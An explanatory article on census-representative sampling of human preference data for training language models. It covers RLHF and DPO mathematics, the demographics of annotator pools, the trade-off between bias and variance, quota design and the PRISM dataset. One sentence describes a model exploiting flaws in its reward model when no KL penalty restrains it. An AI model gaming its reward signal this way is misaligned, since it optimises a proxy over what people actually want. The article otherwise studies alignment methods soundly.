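# Census-representative sampling for human preference data in AI alignment: how it works, what it fixes and what it does not

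## How human preferences train a language model, and why it matters whose they are

Census-representative sampling means recruiting people, or weighting their answers, so that the sample matches a national census on a few traits, such as age, sex and ethnicity. Pollsters have long used this method, and some AI researchers now apply it to preference data. Preference data shows which of several model answers a person prefers, or how highly the person rates each one. Developers use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to rank finished models against one another. The annotators who supply the data are mostly people whom developers can hire easily, and they were not chosen to represent the public.

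Whose preferences train a model matters because some questions have no single best answer. *CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), contains opinions on such prompts, including "would universal basic income help the us economy?" Suppose a model offers two replies. Answer A sets out the evidence from pilot schemes, gives the case for and against, and leaves the conclusion to the reader. Answer B covers the same evidence more briefly and concludes that the policy would help. People could prefer either answer without being mistaken. Someone who dislikes chatbots with political opinions will choose A, while someone who wanted a direct answer to a yes-or-no question may well choose B.

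In the CoVal study, about 1,000 people in 19 countries rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to +10. On a prompt about basic income, they leaned towards balanced answers. On another, about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, two conflicting criteria both had positive average ratings. One was that the answer should leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and the other was that it should include the relevant Islamic context.

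### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between answers to shape how a language model behaves. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and trains it on example answers so that it replies to questions instead of continuing them. The model then writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and annotators say which they prefer. Developers ask for comparisons because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. According to a textbook by Lambert (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a five- or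 eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to "A" or "B" before training.

Next the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model, usually a copy of the first with a new final layer, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number: a prediction of how much people will like the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to the annotators' choices:

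P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1.1 for A gives 75%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only the difference between them matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) averaged over all the comparisons.

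In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The algorithm maximises the expected score minus a penalty, τ × KL. The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model may start exploiting flaws in the reward model and stop improving in any way that people would recognise.

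Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, each relative to the starting model. Lambert describes it as a simpler way to solve the same optimisation problem. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the choice of annotators matters in the same way.

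### What the formula leaves out

Each training example records a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but not who chose between them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context", meaning that it affects the judgements but is never given to the reward model as an input.

In an invented example, 90% of older annotators and 20% of younger ones prefer the balanced answer A on basic income. The reward model fits a single score gap between the two answers to everyone's choices. The best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of all annotators who chose A.

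| Older annotators in the pool | Share of all annotators choosing A | Fitted gap, rA − rB |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | +1.15 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 |

No annotator's preference changes between the first row and the last, but the model trained on the last row learns to prefer the answer that takes a side. The model's preference switches when older annotators fall below about 43% of the pool.

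For two groups, the error in p that comes from a lopsided pool is a simple product:

error = (group's share of the pool − its share of the population) × (difference between the two groups' preferences)

If half the population is older and the pool is 80% older, the error is the 0.3 difference in the share of older people times the 0.7 difference between the age groups' preferences, or 21 percentage points. Matching the sample to the census reduces the first difference to zero for the traits it matches. If the groups agree, the second difference is already zero, so matching does not reduce the error. The formula also assumes that older people in the pool judge as older people in general do. If they do not, some error remains after matching by age.

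Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information on which their access to college may depend. (With more than two answers to rank, the same authors prove, the fitted scores follow a voting rule known as the Borda count.)

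Real reward models reflect disagreement less accurately than the table suggests. When annotators split 55 to 45 between two responses, the gap between the responses' scores should be small, which would show that the question is contested. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models produced similar gaps whether annotators disagreed or agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's individual label.

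### Populations, frames and samples

The terms for describing who answers come from survey research. Suppose a town council wants to know whether the town's adults would accept closing the high street to cars. Those adults are the target population, the people whose preferences the poll should describe. The council cannot reach them all, so it needs a sampling frame, a list or panel from which it can draw participants. The council could use the electoral register, though it omits recent arrivals.

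If the register holds 40,000 names and the council draws 1,000 at random, everyone on it has a one-in-forty chance of selection. In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The council's draw is therefore a probability sample of the people on the register, but not of a population that includes the new arrivals, who have no chance of being selected.

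An interviewer standing outside the railway station at eight in the morning gets a convenience pool instead, made up of people who are easy to reach, in this case commuters. Or the council could get a census-representative sample by paying an online survey company to recruit from its panel of volunteers until the shares by age, sex and ethnicity match the census. The sample may still contain far too many cyclists and hardly any shopkeepers, because the council did not match on cycling or occupation. Both groups have strong views about cars on the high street.

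Even the population that preference data should represent is open to debate. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the workers who label data, the end users of a model, and people the model affects indirectly, such as a patient whose doctor uses it to write clinical notes. A national census describes the residents of one country, who may not resemble the users of a chatbot sold worldwide.

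The sampling frame, the pool from which participants are drawn, matters too. PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the answers, includes census-representative samples for the United Kingdom and the United States, but all 1,500 participants in its survey were English-speaking crowdworkers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines their written replies to a survey question about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the replies, and every other value in less than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. The replies show that people want different things, but they do not by themselves show that the differences follow the traits a census records.

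### How much human judgement still goes into training

A better sample of annotators can change a model only where human preferences enter its training, and developers now use several other training signals as well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls RLHF "arguably the most common approach" to aligning AI systems. Lambert, in his book on the subject (current edition September 2026), describes it as one part of a longer process. Preference training mostly shapes style and the qualities of an answer that are hard to specify. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly train models with programs that check whether a solution is right, and changing the annotators would not alter which solutions pass.

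AI feedback competes directly with human judgement, because a developer can ask an existing model which of two answers is better and train on its reply. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Academic studies find that AI data perform comparably to human data. Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows in what proportions they mix the two. He is a researcher who builds open models, so his account of the closed ones is informed testimony rather than measurement.

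His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but low in bias, while machine-made preferences are consistent but contain systematic errors. But even human judgements that accurately reflect the people who made them may poorly represent what everyone else prefers.

Human preferences can also shape a model through written specifications of behaviour. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a model compares answers using principles that people have written. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI uses it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. The public can influence such a document without supplying any training data. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the survey behind CoVal, participants ranked four answers to each prompt, and researchers compared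 their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

Human preferences can also reach a model indirectly. OpenAI acknowledges that the model it used to apply the Model Spec had itself been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. An unrepresentative pool could therefore affect later models that are not trained on its comparisons, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

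### An accurate estimate and a fair say

People who call for representative preference data want one of two things, and often both. The two are easy to mix because both are called "representative". *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) traces a long history of dispute over the word's meaning in both statistics and politics.

The first aim is accuracy. If 55% of a population would prefer answer A, the share in the data should be close to 55%. A good sample of a thousand people can achieve this for a country of millions, even though it leaves out almost everyone.

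The second aim is to give the people a model affects a fair say. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes a method for drawing a model's principles from the public, rests on the view that developers must take the broader public's values into account when building models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents its dataset as a way to bring more voices into alignment. A proportionate sample does not guarantee a fair say. In the Pell Grant case, even if the company surveyed its customers perfectly, the chatbot would still neglect poorer students because they are a minority of customers. Giving them a fair say might mean weighting their answers above their share of customers, which would give a less accurate picture of what customers want on average. By contrast, an open consultation lets anyone take part, but those who do are rarely typical.

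For people to have a say, their answers must also have some effect. OpenAI says greater legitimacy is a key goal of its survey, but concedes that a heavily automated process may not provide enough of it. The company reviewed the participants' rankings internally, then adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

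## Convenience pools: who the usual annotators are, and what they offer

Several AI developers published surveys of their annotators in the early 2020s. The annotators were mostly small groups of contractors and crowdworkers, and no group resembled a cross-section of a country. But they offered skill, speed and steady work, which are harder to get from a one-off survey of the public.

### The people in the pools

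To train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the respondents, or four people, and Americans made up 17%. With so few respondents, the survey gives only a rough picture even of the 40 contractors.

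Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness came from two groups, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). About 30 "select" workers received the high-priority tasks. A larger general group came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and mostly tried to provoke the model into harmful answers. Google used a vendor to recruit 116 American crowdworkers, who judged whether answers from its LaMDA chatbot were safe. Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) say in *LaMDA* that they took special care to find a representative set of voices, but warn that the raters may not reflect the people who use the model.

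The table compares these pools with American adults. The census figures for age and ethnicity come from *Chain of Alignment* (2024), and the education figure comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic study.

| Pool | Survey respondents | Aged 55 or over | College degree | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | 19 | 5% | 89% | 32% |
| Anthropic, general workers | 115 | 16% | 64% | 82% |
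| Anthropic, select workers | 28 | 0% | 71% | 68% |
| LaMDA safety raters | 116 | 15% | 77% | 41% |
| US adults | – | 37% | 33% | 58% |

All four pools had too many graduates and too few people over 55, although LaMDA's figure for graduates includes people with two-year degrees. The pools differed much more in ethnicity. Only one of Anthropic's 115 general workers was Hispanic, against 19% of American adults, while 27% of LaMDA's raters were Black, more than twice the national share. All the annotators for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, lived in the United Kingdom, and 81% were white (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Because the skew differs between pools, a developer can't correct for it without knowing which pool supplied the data.

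Volunteer annotators select themselves. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated. Only 270 answered a survey announced on the project's Discord server, and they were mostly men. Most of the messages are in English or Spanish. The project began among English-speaking open-source programmers, and well-known figures in Spanish machine learning then publicised it.

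Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, after which the site reveals the names. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By April 2025 the total had passed 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The voters change over time, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, so a model's rank could move because different people are voting.

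Even a perfect demographic survey of the annotators might misdescribe the data, because some people contribute far more than others. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that about 50 of roughly 300 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks on the model. About half of Anthropic's select workers came from Mechanical Turk, but that half supplied 80–85% of all the select workers' comparisons in a typical week. Mechanical Turk paid them by the task, which rewarded speed. To find out whose preferences a dataset contains, a researcher would have to count the judgements from each group as well as the people in it.

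Recent information is patchier. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) notes that OpenAI discloses few details of how it collects feedback, and relies on the InstructGPT figures from two years earlier. ChatGPT's users can now give feedback too, which widens the pool, but those who do are again volunteers. The participants in OpenAI's CoVal dataset took part in a public survey, so their demographics do not show who rates answers for routine training. Academic work can be just as vague. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025) did not collect demographics from its Mechanical Turk workers, and instead cites figures from 2018 for the site as a whole.

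### Do trained models share their annotators' opinions?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. They observed that RLHF can cause a "substantial shift" towards the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy groups (quoted in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, 2023).

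The annotators are an obvious possible cause of a model's leaning towards a particular group of Americans. Of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 89% had a degree. But the published results do not cover income or politics, so outsiders can check only education. Most of the respondents were also not American, which makes it less clear why their influence would produce that leaning.

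The company's instructions could produce the same resemblance. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An answer's rank therefore depended on the company's priorities as well as the annotator's. Ziems and colleagues say more generally that a project manager, or the client paying for the labels, often decides which values annotators should apply. A model could drift towards the opinions of educated liberals because educated liberals wrote the instructions, even if the annotators had other views.

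Some of the shift may also come from the way researchers measure similarity. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that models tend to look most like the groups whose answers are most evenly spread across the options. A model that chooses between two options at random will look closer to a group that splits 55 to 45 than to one that splits 90 to 10, although it shares no opinion with either. The same pattern appeared in the polls that Santurkar and colleagues used. It partly explains their findings, but the raw answers of three chat-tuned models from Meta's Llama family did not follow it.

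The resemblance is good reason to suspect that the annotators influenced the model, but the instructions they were given could also explain it. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on judgements from different groups of annotators, with every group comparing the same answers under the same instructions.

### What a developer gets for the money

Convenience pools are cheap and quick. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 per conversation, and Upwork workers $20 an hour. Chatbot Arena gives its voters free access to the models instead of paying them, and in early 2024 it was collecting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day.

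Regular annotators also get better at the job. Anthropic's researchers talked to the select workers every day on Slack, where they discussed difficult cases and sent out new guidance, and the workers reported software faults. This suits a developer that keeps changing its model and needs new comparisons every week. Someone who takes a single survey has little time to learn that a model invents web addresses, or to make a habit of checking them.

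Developers can also select for skill. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic favoured annotators who wrote well because it hypothesised that they would also be better at judging answers. For an earlier text-summarisation project, OpenAI hired and trained its own labellers instead of using a crowdsourcing site. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that these labellers were more likely to be white and American.

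Selecting annotators for consistency can also exclude people for their opinions. OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers themselves, then tested how often candidates for the InstructGPT job agreed with them. They used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, both for ranking answers and for flagging sensitive text, which included anything political or judgemental. Screening out candidates who disagree with the researchers about whether a paragraph contains a factual error may well remove careless workers, since one side must be wrong, but screening out those who disagree about whether a joke is offensive removes people for their opinions. Applying the same test to a census-representative sample would filter its opinions too, even if the people who remained still matched the census on age and sex.

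When Anthropic asked workers to review each other's conversations, Bai and colleagues found that agreement between the reviewer and the worker who wrote a conversation was a poor guide to its quality. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between the model's answers on those topics was harder. A developer that dropped everyone with a low score would lose some of the people who tested the model hardest.

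Employers also cannot simply hire annotators to match the census. OpenAI says that, for legal reasons, it could not choose contractors by demographic criteria. It instead asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech.

### Where skill matters more than representativeness

When a question has a checkable answer, the public's preferences don't matter. A program that crashes on empty input has a fault, even if most people would prefer it to a longer program that works. The best annotator is someone who can find the fault, so a developer gains nothing by recruiting programmers whose ages match the population's.

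The same applies to checking facts. Anthropic's instructions included a made-up answer about introducing a new dog to a cat. It gave an invented statistic, that 70% of homes with several pets have problems between the animals, and wrongly claimed that feeding them together always works. If most people found the answer convincing, a representative sample would accurately record their mistake, and the reward model would learn to score such answers highly. Google told the raters who checked LaMDA's facts to look up every claim, which depends more on patience than on having a typical background.

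Expertise helps less when the question is about values. An economist can check whether two answers on basic income describe the pilot schemes correctly, but has no special authority on whether a chatbot should take a side. LaMDA's safety rules covered opinions "likely to incite strong disagreement", and whether an opinion does that depends on who hears it. Google's raters all worked in the United States, and Thoppilan and colleagues left it to future research to test whether the raters' judgements would apply elsewhere.

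Contractors marked 7.7% of the training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for moral judgement. These figures suggest that openly contested questions are a small part of ordinary use, but they understate the role of taste, since people can still disagree about the length, tone and number of warnings in a factual answer. Many tasks mix fact and taste, so a developer could ask experts to remove the answers that contain errors, and then ask a wider sample to choose among the rest.

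Chiang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena's votes agree well with those of expert raters. This is evidence that the voters judge competently, but not that they judge as the public would, because the experts are not a sample of the public either.

### When a large biased sample beats a small representative one

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a population prefers shorter answers, and the true figure is 50%. Two kinds of error can throw off the estimate. Bias comes from asking the wrong mix of people, and it stays the same however many of them answer. Variance comes from chance, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The typical size of the total error combines them:

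error = √(bias² + variance)

When a share p is estimated from n independent judgements, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p) / n. Its square root is the chance error, which is 50 / √n percentage points for a 50/50 question.

Suppose the share of older people in a convenience pool is 30 points too high, and older and younger people differ by 20 points on the question. The bias is then 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. With 10,000 judgements the chance error is only 0.5 points, so the total error is √(36 + 0.25), or about 6.0 points. A representative sample of 500 has a chance error of 2.2 points. It can also be biased, because matching never covers everything. The sample in *Chain of Alignment* matched American adults on gender, age and party but was still more optimistic about AI than they were. If the sample of 500 has a bias of 1 point, its total error is √(1 + 5), or about 2.4 points.

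| Sample | Bias | Chance error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 convenience judgements, age groups 20 points apart | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 500 representative judgements | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 convenience judgements, age groups 4 points apart | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

On the first question, the 10,000 judgements are no more informative than those of 69 people drawn perfectly at random, and collecting a million more from the same pool would barely help.

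The last row uses the same lopsided pool for a question on which the age groups nearly agree, and here the convenience pool is more accurate. This would be true even if the representative sample had no bias, because a sample of 500 people still has a chance error of 2.2 points. In this example, the convenience pool is more accurate whenever its bias is below about 2.4 points, which means that older and younger people differ by less than 8 points. But a developer with only the convenience pool may not know how far apart the groups are in the population.

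The formula also treats every judgement as independent, so it understates the error of a pool where a few people make most of the judgements. If 50 annotators give 200 judgements each, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11. The 10,000 judgements then carry as much information as about 900 independent ones. On the question where the age groups nearly agree, the pool's error rises from 1.3 points to 2.0, and its advantage over the representative sample almost disappears.

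### Careless, dishonest and automated answers

Some paid participants click without reading, and others lie about who they are. Matching an online sample to the census solves neither problem, because such a sample still relies on paid participants to answer honestly. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, but one participant in ten clicks at random. The measured share falls to 68%, because random clicks pull every result towards 50%.

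The usual defence in data labelling is to mix in questions whose answers the researchers already know. Bai and colleagues found this hard to adapt to open-ended conversations, where every worker discusses something different. Chatbot Arena looks for suspicious voting instead. It compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models, then combines the results to test whether the user's votes fit the usual pattern. This could catch someone who always votes for one company's model. It could also flag an honest voter whose tastes differ sharply from those of earlier visitors, which is a problem for a site that wants a diverse public.

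Language models make cheating easier, because a participant can get a comparison from one for a tiny fraction of what a developer pays for a human judgement. Kilcher and colleagues concede that some OpenAssistant volunteers may have used automated tools to enter data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that participants were asked not to use a language model to write their survey answers, but they could have ignored the request. Attention checks are unlikely to help much, since they test whether someone has read the question, and a language model processes the whole question. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the journal *PNAS* that AI agents can pass the checks that online surveys use.

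Automated answers distort results differently from random clicks because they all lean the same way. If one participant in ten hands the task to a model that always picks A, the 70% becomes 73%. Automated answers also make groups look more alike. If a tenth of each age group in the basic-income example used that model, the measured share preferring A would rise from 90% to 91% in one group and from 20% to 28% in the other, narrowing the gap from 70 points to 63. The developer would then be training a new model partly on an older model's answers while believing they came from people.

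Demographic quotas may also tempt participants to lie about who they are. Participants report their own age and ethnicity, so when a survey has filled its places for young graduates and still needs people over 65, a dishonest participant can get in by claiming to be 70. The sample would match the census on paper, but the false answers would be concentrated in the groups the developer most wanted to hear from.

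## Recruiting a sample that matches the census

To match a sample to the census, a researcher sets quotas for the number of participants from each group, then recruits people to fill them. Before recruiting, the researcher has to decide which population and which traits to match, and whether to match the traits one at a time or in combination.

### Whose census?

A sample matched to the census represents a country's residents, whether or not they use chatbots. That suits a developer whose model will affect people who never chose it, such as benefit claimants whose letters a government office answers with a chatbot. A developer who mainly wants to please customers would do better to match the sample to its own user records. Residents and users can differ a lot. Of the 1,500 participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed in late 2023, 78% had used a language model directly, but only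 7% used one every day. At that rate, a sample of 300 would include about 20 daily users, who presumably send far more than their share of prompts.

A study of several countries needs a rule for dividing its participants among them. If India and Italy share 1,000 participants by population, Italy gets about 40, too few to show what Italians want. If each country gets 500, the combined average gives one Italian the weight of about 25 Indians.

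Eligibility rules narrow the population further. PRISM sought people who lived in the country where they were born, to avoid filling its samples with expatriates, but this rule also excludes immigrants. The 179 people who got in despite the rule stayed in the dataset. Participants also needed fluent English and a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who go online only by phone.

### Choosing traits and setting quotas

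Researchers can match a sample to the census only on traits that the census reports and the recruitment company has recorded for its members. A trait is worth matching if the company's members differ from the public on it and people's preferences vary with it. In practice, researchers often use whichever traits the company offers.

Prolific, which connects researchers with paid participants online, sells representative samples for the United Kingdom and the United States. The standard version matches age, sex and ethnicity, and other versions match political affiliation or region. None matches education, so none would correct the surplus of graduates found in the early annotator pools. Prolific says it plans to add education.

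How each trait is divided into categories matters as much as which traits are matched. Prolific sorts people into White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other, following the UK's Office for National Statistics. Without a Hispanic category, an American sample can meet every target and still contain the wrong number of Hispanic people. The oldest age bracket is 55 and over, so a sample could meet that target with people in their late fifties and include nobody over 70.

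Quotas can apply to each trait singly or to combinations of traits. Suppose a researcher wants 300 Americans, half of them women and 37% of them aged 55 or over. With single quotas, this sample would meet both targets:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or over | 111 | 0 | 111 |
| Under 55 | 39 | 150 | 189 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Crossed quotas prevent this by setting a target for each combination, such as 56 women aged 55 or over. But the number of combinations, or cells, grows quickly. Prolific's standard sample crosses five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups, which makes 50 cells. Adding three levels of education would make 150, and adding four regions would make 600, twice the number of people in the sample.

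Prolific says it first gives each cell one place, then shares out the rest by population. A group that makes up 0.2% of the population would have a proportional share of 0.6 of a person in a sample of 300, but it gets at least one person, who may be its only member in the sample. Read literally, this rule also leaves the largest cells with fewer places. A cell with 14% of the population would get 36 places out of 300 instead of 42. In a sample of 3,000, it would get 414 instead of 420, so the distortion almost disappears.

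### How much 300 people can tell a developer

In a strictly proportional sample of 300, a cell holding 4% of the population gets 12 people. If the researcher drew them at random and their group were evenly split on a question, the margin of error would be 1.96 times the chance error, which is 50 / √n points for n people:

margin = 98 / √n

About 95% of random samples give an estimate within this distance of the true figure.

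| Group | People | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 300 | ±5.7 points |
| Women | 150 | ±8.0 points |
| A cell with 4% of the population | 12 | ±28 points |

If 7 of the 12 people prefer answer A, the estimate is 58%, but the true share could easily be anywhere between 30% and 86% (the formula is only approximate for so few people), so the developer can't tell which answer the group prefers. The 12 people still give their group the right weight in the overall result, but learning what the group wants would take many more people.

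To reduce the cell's margin to 5.7 points, the researcher would need 300 people from that cell, which means 7,500 in a proportional sample. Prolific currently caps its standard American sample at 4,500. Pollsters often refuse to report results for very small groups. The UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion's *UMass Lowell / YouGov Survey of American Adults Methodology Statement* (2026) sets a minimum of 50 respondents, which a 4% cell would reach only in a proportional sample of at least 1,250.

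All these margins assume random selection. Companies that recruit volunteers online do not select at random, so the real errors may be larger.

### Finding people to fill the places

Prolific fills places mostly first come, first served. Common cells fill quickly, while rare ones stay open until an eligible participant logs on. Prolific expects a representative sample to take two to four days. If places remain after 48 hours, the researcher can drop the age limits on them. In the company's example, two unfilled places for Asian women aged 28 to 37 open to Asian women of any age.

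Prolific then scores the sample by counting how many of the participants' traits match the places they filled. In its example, 900 of 1,000 participants match on all three traits, 80 on two and 20 on one, which makes 2,880 matches out of a possible 3,000, or 96%. The score does not show whether the mismatches are concentrated in one group. If all 100 mismatched participants were younger people in places reserved for those aged 55 or over, the older group's share would drop from 37% to 27%, and the score would still be 96%.

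Any adult can join the panel of the polling company YouGov, but YouGov's *Methodology* explains that only the members it selects can take a given survey. Members report traits such as age and education when they join, so the company can invite a group that resembles the population. When the panel itself falls short of census benchmarks, the company recruits more people from the underrepresented groups, according to YouGov's *How we ensure our samples reflect the real world*.

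For American surveys, YouGov avoids the problem of multiplying cells by matching individuals. As YouGov (2026) describes the method, it starts with anonymous records from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and draws a random sample of them. It can't contact the people in these records, so for each one it looks for the most similar member of its own panel. A record might describe a 62-year-old Black woman with a degree, and the closest available panellist might be a 60-year-old Black woman with a degree. The program measures closeness with a weighted sum of the differences on each trait:

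distance = w₁ × (difference in age) + w₂ × (difference in education) + …

A large weight on a trait forces a nearly exact match on it.

Matching works if panel members give the same answers, on average, as other people with the same matched traits. YouGov considers this assumption plausible in most cases because it matches on many traits. The assumption is especially doubtful for questions about chatbots, because everyone on the panel takes surveys online. YouGov notes that it could not match on computer use because everyone on the panel has experience with computers. A 75-year-old who fills in web surveys for points may well take to a chatbot more readily than a neighbour of the same age, sex and education who never goes online.

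Matching also depends on how many candidates the pollsters can choose from. In the survey YouGov conducted for the UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion in March 2026, 1,999 people started the questionnaire. Of these, 452 were ineligible, 85 did not finish and 176 failed an attention check. The pollsters removed another 194 for poor-quality data, which left 1,092 people for 1,000 places. They could therefore reject only one in twelve in the final matching step. Most of the sample's resemblance to the population must have come from choosing whom to invite and from weighting the answers afterwards.

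Random recruitment approaches people instead of waiting for volunteers, but most of those approached still don't take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) covers a June 2026 survey of its panel of randomly selected American adults. Of the panellists sampled, 86% responded. The overall response rate, which also counts everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it, was 3%.

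### Representative and balanced samples

A census-representative sample gives each group its share of the population. A balanced sample gives each group roughly the same number of places, whatever its share. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population, and 80% of the minority but only 40% of the majority prefer answer A. In the population as a whole, 44% prefer A. With 300 places, the two designs would typically give these results:

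| Sample | Minority participants | Largest margin of error for the minority | Share of the whole sample choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 30 | ±18 points | 44% |
| Balanced | 150 | ±8 points | 60% |

The balanced sample is much better for finding out what the minority wants. But if a developer trained a reward model on it without weighting the answers, the model would learn to score A higher, although most of the population prefers B. The representative sample gets the overall preference right but gives only a rough estimate of what the minority wants.

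PRISM used both designs. It recruited participants through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour for a survey and a set of conversations that together took 70 minutes on average. For the United Kingdom and the United States, it used Prolific's representative samples, matched on age, ethnicity and gender, and opened 300 places in each country, the minimum for such a sample.

Prolific offered no representative samples elsewhere, and recruiting whoever came first would have filled the dataset with a few nationalities. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, and nearly half of the 21,084 in Europe were Portuguese, German or Polish. The researchers therefore set up 31 more studies, one per country except for a single study covering Asia. They aimed for a similar number of participants from each world region, and balanced men and women where they could. New Zealand, with 389 eligible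 workers, supplied 77 participants, while Portugal, with 3,284, supplied 7. Balancing regions could not add countries missing from the pool, and 94% of the participants from the Middle East were from Israel.

### What went wrong with PRISM's census samples

The two representative samples were skewed, partly because cyberattacks interrupted some participants, and other people had taken their places by the time they returned. The researchers kept both groups, which raised the totals to 386 in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom. (One of the paper's appendices swaps these figures.) *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* gives two further reasons for the skew. Prolific reassigned places that were slow to fill, such as those for people over 65, and it did not match combinations of traits to the census, though it now describes its quotas as crossed.

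The researchers excluded more people from the comparison with the census. They left out non-binary participants, because the census figures had no category for them, and anyone who had withheld a trait or had not completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. That left 297 people in the American sample and 283 in the British one. The British sample was fairly close to the census, especially with the two oldest age groups combined. The American sample had too many white and middle-aged people and too few in a combined category that included Hispanic, Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants.

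The researchers then tried to select 300 people from each sample in census proportions. Those proportions worked out to 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24 in one cell, and for another the data contained no Asian women aged 45 to 54. The researchers could remove surplus participants but not add missing ones, so the samples shrank to 230 Americans and 243 Britons. Even then, some groups' shares differed from the census by about 7 percentage points. The British sample had too few people over 65, and the American one had too many white people.

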